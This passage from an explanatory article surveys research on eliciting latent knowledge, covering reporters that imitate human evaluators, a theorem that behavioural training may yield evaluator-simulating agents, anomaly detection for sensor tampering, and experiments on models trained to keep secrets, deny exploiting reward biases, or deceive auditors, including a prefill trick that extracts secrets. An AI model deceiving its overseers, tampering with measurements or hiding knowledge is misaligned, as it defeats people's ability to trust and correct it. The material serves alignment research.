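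One proposal was to require the reporter's answers to change smoothly. In a series of robberies, a screen goes up in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator's answer switches from "the diamond was stolen" to "the diamond is safe". The developers could penalise such jumps between similar latent states. But a predictor might represent the world as sentences. Inserting the word "not" would then barely change the latent state but would reverse its meaning, so the direct translator's answers would be the ones that jump.

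Other proposals limited the reporter to a small, fixed set of the predictor's internal values for each question. This assumes that the predictor always stores a given kind of fact in the same place. But it might store claims in a growing list, where each claim's position depends on the order in which the predictor computed them. Letting the reporter choose where to look brings back the problem with the order of computation.

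The lack of fixed places for the predictor's knowledge also weakens a proposal by Demski. He suggested making the smallest change to the latent state that changes one of the reporter's answers, then rerunning the later steps to see whether its other answers remain plausible. But a bad reporter could treat one part of the latent state as a signal. The smallest change would then be to write a message there, and the reporter would answer as a person would if told to imagine the change.

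Developers might also train a series of gradually stronger predictors and update the reporter a little each time. A simple predictor should be easy to translate, and small updates might keep the reporter honest. But a predictor could acquire a second way of forecasting, for example by tracking gliders in the Game of Life where it used to track cells. Even if the predictor gives the new method little weight at first, the reporter needs a whole new set of definitions to translate it. Adding a human simulator for that method alone could be easier, and the reporter's honesty would then depend on how the predictor stored a fact.

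### Models inside the predictor

The predictor might build models of its own while it works. After identifying the objects in a room, for example, it could train a small model to simulate how they interact. That inner model may have latent knowledge. It may also be different for every input, so the reporter could not use a translation learned in advance and would need to train an inner reporter each time.

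The same choice arises one level down, where an inner reporter could translate the inner model or imitate what people would say about it. Both would satisfy the outer training. Christiano and colleagues also describe a predictor that uses an inner model to decide which calculations to carry out on a kind of scratchpad. Those calculations may also produce knowledge, which gives the reporter two more places to search.

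"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" makes only tentative suggestions for extracting knowledge held by a model inside the predictor. The reporter could learn to locate this inner model and show it to people, who would then apply a solution to ELK themselves. Developers could also require evidence that each answer came from a sound method, or hope that a solution for the outer model carries over to inner ones. According to the paper, it is hard to say what the inner training should aim for without a solution for the basic case.

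### An impossibility theorem

In June 2026, Friedl, Ward, Rapoport, Everitt and Richens proved a general version of the problem with the two reporters. Their paper, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, shows that training based only on an agent's behaviour cannot guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct.

The proof uses causal influence diagrams, which are Bayesian networks with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and rewards. A change of circumstances replaces some of the network's probabilities. An agent is a rule that gives a policy for each set of circumstances, and it is robustly capable if the policy is always optimal. An answer is honest if the agent's own model of the world gives it the highest probability. An evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. An evaluation simulator, such as the human simulator, is an agent that always gives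 the answer the evaluator would believe.

The theorem assumes that

- the agent and the developers use the same set of variables, which rules out an ontology mismatch, and each question refers unambiguously to one of them,
- the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances, and
- the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them.

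The strategy may therefore produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare two goals. One rewards the answer most likely to be true, and the other rewards the answer the evaluator is most likely to give. In training these are always the same answer, so the same policies are optimal for both goals. An agent that pursues the second goal perfectly in all circumstances is thus also optimal for the first throughout training. An indifferent strategy may select this agent, even though it will answer wrongly whenever the evaluator would.

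In one of the paper's examples, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect and gets every label right. An agent trained on those labels could learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. The labels fit both, so they don't determine what the agent will do with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

A companion theorem shows that if the agent can learn to predict the mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest under some further conditions, because copying the mistakes earns more reward. Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect.

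The paper also has a more hopeful result. Under similar conditions, a capable enough agent's best guess will be true if its observations are enough to settle the question. Its honest answers are then the true ones, so an evaluator who could always see the truth would reward honesty by rewarding true answers.

The impossibility theorem depends mostly on the assumption of indifference. This is close to assuming that the developers have no way to favour the honest agent, and the theorem shows only that a dishonest one may result. Its definition of honesty is also too coarse for the SmartVault. In the example with action X, the predictor gives tampering a probability of 49 per cent, so the most probable answer to "Will there be tampering?" is no. The human simulator gives it 25 per cent and also answers no, although the owner would want to reject a plan with either probability of tampering.

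The theorem leaves open strategies that use the model's internals, because its framework defines an agent only by its policy in each set of circumstances. These strategies include the penalties on complexity, computation time and reading late values, which favour one agent over another because of how it computes its answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest future work on feedback from interpretability, the study of how models compute their outputs, but they do not prove that any such strategy would succeed.

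## How has the term been used since the report?

Writers who continued to debate ELK itself kept the original sense of "predictor". In 2023, some writers began using the word for language models. Most experimenters have studied some other kind of trained model, and many do not use the word.

### Why have a predictor?

A forum post, *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, explains the predictor by imagining ELK without one. Suppose developers train an AI directly on questions paired with answers that people have worked out. Even if every answer is correct, the AI only has to reason roughly as well as people do. Whether it aims at true answers or at answers people will like, it will then fail on a question far beyond them, because it never learned in training how to answer one.

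A predictor does not have this limit because it trains on sensor recordings, which nobody has to understand or label. The reporter can then answer hard questions by looking up what the predictor has worked out. On this view, the human simulator is one example of a reporter that does its own reasoning. Another might reason in inhuman ways, answer every training question correctly and still fail on harder ones. The post attributes the problem to the reporter's structure and abilities, and argues against attributing it to the reporter's motives.

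The argument depends on questions that people answer by reasoning. According to the post, an AI might learn more if people had merely observed the answers, for example by waiting to see how an experiment turned out. The argument also works best for a reporter that starts with no knowledge. Developers can now build a reporter from a language model that has already learned a great deal by predicting text. The predictor and the reporter are then largely the same network.

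### The normal reason for a forecast

In November 2022, Christiano described mechanistic anomaly detection, a new approach for the Alignment Research Center. It keeps the same predictor but doesn't require anyone to translate its latent state. Developers only need to determine whether the predictor forecasts a diamond on screen for the normal reason.

One way to detect tampering is to first collect cases without tampering in which the model predicts that the diamond will stay in view. The next step is to look for an explanation of how the model's weights produce these predictions, for instance that the camera picks up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. Each new plan is then checked to see whether the same explanation accounts for the model's prediction. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture does not change, but the explanation fails because the atoms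 did not stay where they were.

The proposal allows for a little undetected tampering in the training cases. In the simplest version, the diamond stays in view for one of several separate reasons, and reason *k* has probability *p*ₖ. The developers choose a small number ε that is larger than the total probability of all the bad reasons. A set of reasons *S* is "plausibly good" if

Σ *p*ₖ over *S* ≥ (1 − ε) × Σ *p*ₖ over all reasons

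The developers reject a plan if some plausibly good set fails to explain its forecast. In an invented example, nobody attempts a theft in 98 per cent of training cases, the vault stops a thief in 1.9 per cent, and tampering hides a theft in 0.1 per cent. With ε at 1 per cent, a plausibly good set must include both honest reasons but can leave out tampering, so the developers reject only the tampering plans. With ε at 3 per cent, "nobody attempts a theft" is a plausibly good set by itself, so they also reject plans that stop a thief.

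The same thing happens at any ε if the training cases contain no attempted thefts, since a clever new defence is then as abnormal as tampering. Vaniver, commenting on the Alignment Research Center post, thinks the typical important case is like this. Christiano tentatively suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. A real defence affects both the camera and the plate by keeping the diamond safe, while a robber has to tamper with each separately. Christiano put the idea aside until there was a workable definition of "explanation", which the approach still lacked.

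The general version of the method no longer needs a predictor and applies to any model combined with some property of its output. One of Christiano's examples is a model that forecasts videos accurately during training only because it expects this to help it survive, and later gives false forecasts for its own ends. The SmartVault's predictor, by contrast, makes accurate forecasts throughout. Christiano also thought that existing models posed hard anomaly detection problems but no hard instances of ELK, and he recommended experiments on anomaly detection.

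### Language models and their "camera"

*Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, treats a pretrained language model as a predictor. Such a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The model's "camera" is the whole process that turns the world into training text. People write things, some of the writing reaches the internet, and developers scrape, filter and tokenise it.

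The model has hidden states that represent aspects of the world, and it models how the camera turns some of them into observations. Other states, such as the wall on which the SmartVault's camera hangs, never appear in any observation. Training text doesn't arrive in chronological order as video frames do, so the model must also infer the date of a text as a hidden state. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that a capable model could represent only the author of a text, because what people write depends so much on their surroundings. They expect it to represent those surroundings in more detail than distant events.

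A prompt gives the model an observation to assume. The model infers which hidden states would make that observation likely and forecasts what follows. If the prompt implies that somebody will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the model should infer that the treasure is there today.

However, a user can condition only on observations. If *o* is "the camera shows a diamond", *s* is a possible state of the world and *y* is some later observation, the model computes

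P(*y* | *o*) = Σ P(*y* | *s*, *o*) P(*s* | *o*)

The sum includes states in which a photograph covers the lens. Conditioning on the fact that the diamond is in the room would remove those states, but no prompt can do this directly. Similarly, putting "New York Times" at the top of a prompt does not condition the model on the newspaper having published the article. A web address in the training data would be better evidence, but somebody could fake that too.

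Hubinger and colleagues propose using predictors without extracting their latent knowledge. For example, a user could condition the model on a researcher starting a project and ask for an observation of the outcome a year later. The model has to predict what the researcher does in between, and the useful part appears in its ordinary output. The user still has to judge whether that output is good. The model might also predict text written by another AI, possibly a malign one, and much of the paper concerns ways to prevent this.

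The proposal depends on the model being a predictor, which Hubinger and colleagues present as one hypothesis among several. A language model might instead be a loose collection of heuristics or an agent with aims of its own. They are especially unsure about models that developers have trained further by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. If p(*x*) is the original probability of a text *x*, r(*x*) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result of this training is

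q(*x*) ∝ p(*x*) e^(r(*x*)/β)

This optimum reweights the original forecasts, much as conditioning does, and Hubinger and colleagues count it as another way to condition. But real training may not reach it, and if β is small, the reward can overwhelm the original probabilities. These concerns matter more now than in 2023 because developers train most of the models people use with a great deal of reinforcement learning.

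### The first experiments

One of the four datasets in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) is the closest thing to a working SmartVault. Each case is a short Python program in which a vault starts with a diamond inside, and a protector and a robber then run code that can change the vault. Three measurements follow: the greatest shine of anything inside, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber removes the diamond, but a rock of equal hardness stays behind and the protector's code has rigged the other two measurements.

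A language model with 350 million parameters learned to predict the measurements from the program, which makes it a predictor in the original sense. It was never trained on whether the diamond was really there. The reporters were mostly linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of a network's activations. The researchers had 5,000 trusted programs, in which the measurements were always right, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 10 per cent of the untrusted programs, the measurements showed a diamond that was gone.

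A probe trained on the trusted programs could learn either "the diamond is there" or "all the measurements are positive", because the labels fit both. Another method trained the probe to recognise programs whose measurements disagreed with each other, on the theory that something must have interfered with them. Roger and colleagues scored each method by its AUROC, which here is the chance that it ranks a random real diamond above a random fake result, so guessing would score 0.5.

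Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. It is unclear whether they came close to a probe trained on the true answers, because none did according to the paper's text, but all four did according to its summary table. For another dataset, the language model GPT-4 wrote stories in which an AI has to reach a profit target and sometimes deceives the auditors instead. The disagreement probe did best on these stories but was far from perfect, and some baselines ranked the fake successes above the real ones. On a dataset about whether computer functions were correct or merely passed their tests, no method improved much on the baselines.

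In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) replaced the predictor with language models they had trained to make mistakes. Each of their 96 models answered one kind of question correctly if the name "Alice" was in the prompt and wrongly if the name was "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model given "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

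The researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. For Alice, the truth and the model's output are the same, so a probe could learn to track either. Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes tracked the output. To measure success, Mallen and colleagues used

share of gap recovered = (A − A_floor) / (A_ceiling − A_floor)

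where A is the probe's AUROC. The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's wrong answers and the ceiling from one trained on Alice's correct answers. The best method scored 0.79, with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about 75 per cent of the gap. It recovered 89 per cent when the test questions were no harder than the training questions.

These results are encouraging for probes. But unlike the SmartVault's predictor, the models were directly trained to compute the truth that the probes later found, because their training included correct answers in Alice's prompts.

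Mallen and colleagues also fitted anomaly detectors to Alice's easy questions. The best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. Later results were less consistent. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports good detection on some tasks but no detector that worked on all of them. EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, reported in its *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* that methods that analysed the model's mechanisms did not consistently beat methods that used only its activations. Researchers still use quirky models as a test, for example in *MechELK* (2026).

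### Planted secrets

The word "predictor" has dropped out of some recent accounts of ELK. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) explains the direct translator and the human simulator without it, and the impossibility theorem of the same year is about an agent. Many current experiments use language models that researchers have trained to hold a secret.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a word without ever writing it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), from the same project, adds a model that tailors its advice to the user's gender while denying that it knows the user's gender, and one that follows encoded instructions in its prompt without revealing them. A smaller language model, acting as an auditor, has to guess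 the secret. The researchers give it either words read from the secret-keeping model's intermediate layers or text they have tricked that model into writing.

The most effective trick was to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. With this trick, the auditor succeeded over 90 per cent of the time with the gender and encoded-instruction models. Reading the activations also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret may not be in the activations at that moment. The SmartVault's predictor cannot avoid using its hidden facts by refusing, which should make its latent state easier to read. But it produces only video, so the trick of having the model finish a sentence would not work on it.

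Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained something closer to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues had in mind. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, fine-tuned to answer questions in ordinary language about that model's activations. If *v* is an activation from the model and *h* is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder in the question, the researchers replace *h* with

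*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

which adds *v* after scaling it to the length of *h*. The oracle trained on about a million examples. Some asked about the model's instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and some asked for the words before or after a passage. None involved a model with a planted secret.

The oracle still got the encoded instruction right 59 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. For the secret word, the figures were 21 and 4 per cent. However, an oracle might merely reconstruct the prompt from the activations and then do its own reasoning about it, like the human simulator. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 fictional people and gave them prompts containing only a name. The oracles for the open models got a fact such as the person's favourite food right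 about 14 per cent of the time, against about 5 per cent without oracle training. So they recover some information that is not in the prompt, though not much, and they often give wrong answers without any sign of doubt.

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) put the reporter inside the model. They trained a small set of extra weights, called an honest persona, which switches on after the model has answered and reviews the answer. The test model had learned to exploit invented biases in the system that rewards it, such as a preference for answers that mention country populations, and to deny doing so. The persona caught 96.6 per cent of the answers that exploited a bias and cleared 95.3 per cent of the others, an average of 96 per cent. By the same measure, the untreated model scores 50 per cent, and an ordinary model reviewing the answers from outside scores 72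 per cent. The paper compares the persona's result with a baseline near zero, but that baseline counts only the exploiting answers.

Dietz and colleagues recognised that a persona trained on reviews an outsider could have written might learn to imitate an outsider, so they had another AI write the reviews after seeing both a neutral and a biased version of the model's instructions. The persona often named the invented bias correctly, which an outsider could not do. Still, it may have recalled the bias from the model's weights instead of reading what the model computed for that answer. It could often list the biases in an empty conversation, and a version that read the model's original activations from the answer did worse, averaging 85 to 87 per cent.

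### A fact that nobody planted

Chereddy (2026), in *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, studied a video model trained to name the activity in a clip. The model labelled both a clip of a ball hitting the pins and a clip of a ball going into the gutter "bowling". The difference between its activations for the two clips more than tripled from the sixth layer to the last. Copying the output of a single component from one run into the other reproduced 37 to 60 per cent of the final difference.

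Chereddy concludes that the model represents success and failure although its labels don't distinguish them. If so, the model learned the distinction without anyone deliberately training it to, but it learned by classifying videos rather than forecasting them. The evidence is weak because any two clips differ in many ways. A probe could distinguish the clips perfectly from the first layer. Chereddy attributes this to superficial differences and accepts that the difference in later layers might also reflect something like the background.

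| Study | In place of the predictor | In place of the reporter | Source of the hidden fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roger and colleagues | Model that predicts measurements | Mostly linear probes | Learned by prediction |
| Mallen and colleagues | Model that errs for "Bob" | Linear probes | Pretraining and correct labels for "Alice" |
| Cywiński and colleagues | Model that keeps a secret | Smaller auditor model | Planted by training, or encoded in the prompt |
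| Karvonen and colleagues | Mostly models with planted facts | Fine-tuned copy of the original model | Mostly planted by training |
| Dietz and colleagues | Model that exploits invented biases | Extra weights in the same model | Planted by training |
| Chereddy | Video classifier | None, apart from a failed probe | Learned by classification, if at all |

### Unrelated predictors

In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, the predictor is a being or machine that forecasts whether a person will take one box or two and decides beforehand whether to put money in one of them. In joint-embedding video models, the predictor is a component that uses the network's internal representation of one part of a video to estimate its representation of another part, rather than the footage itself.
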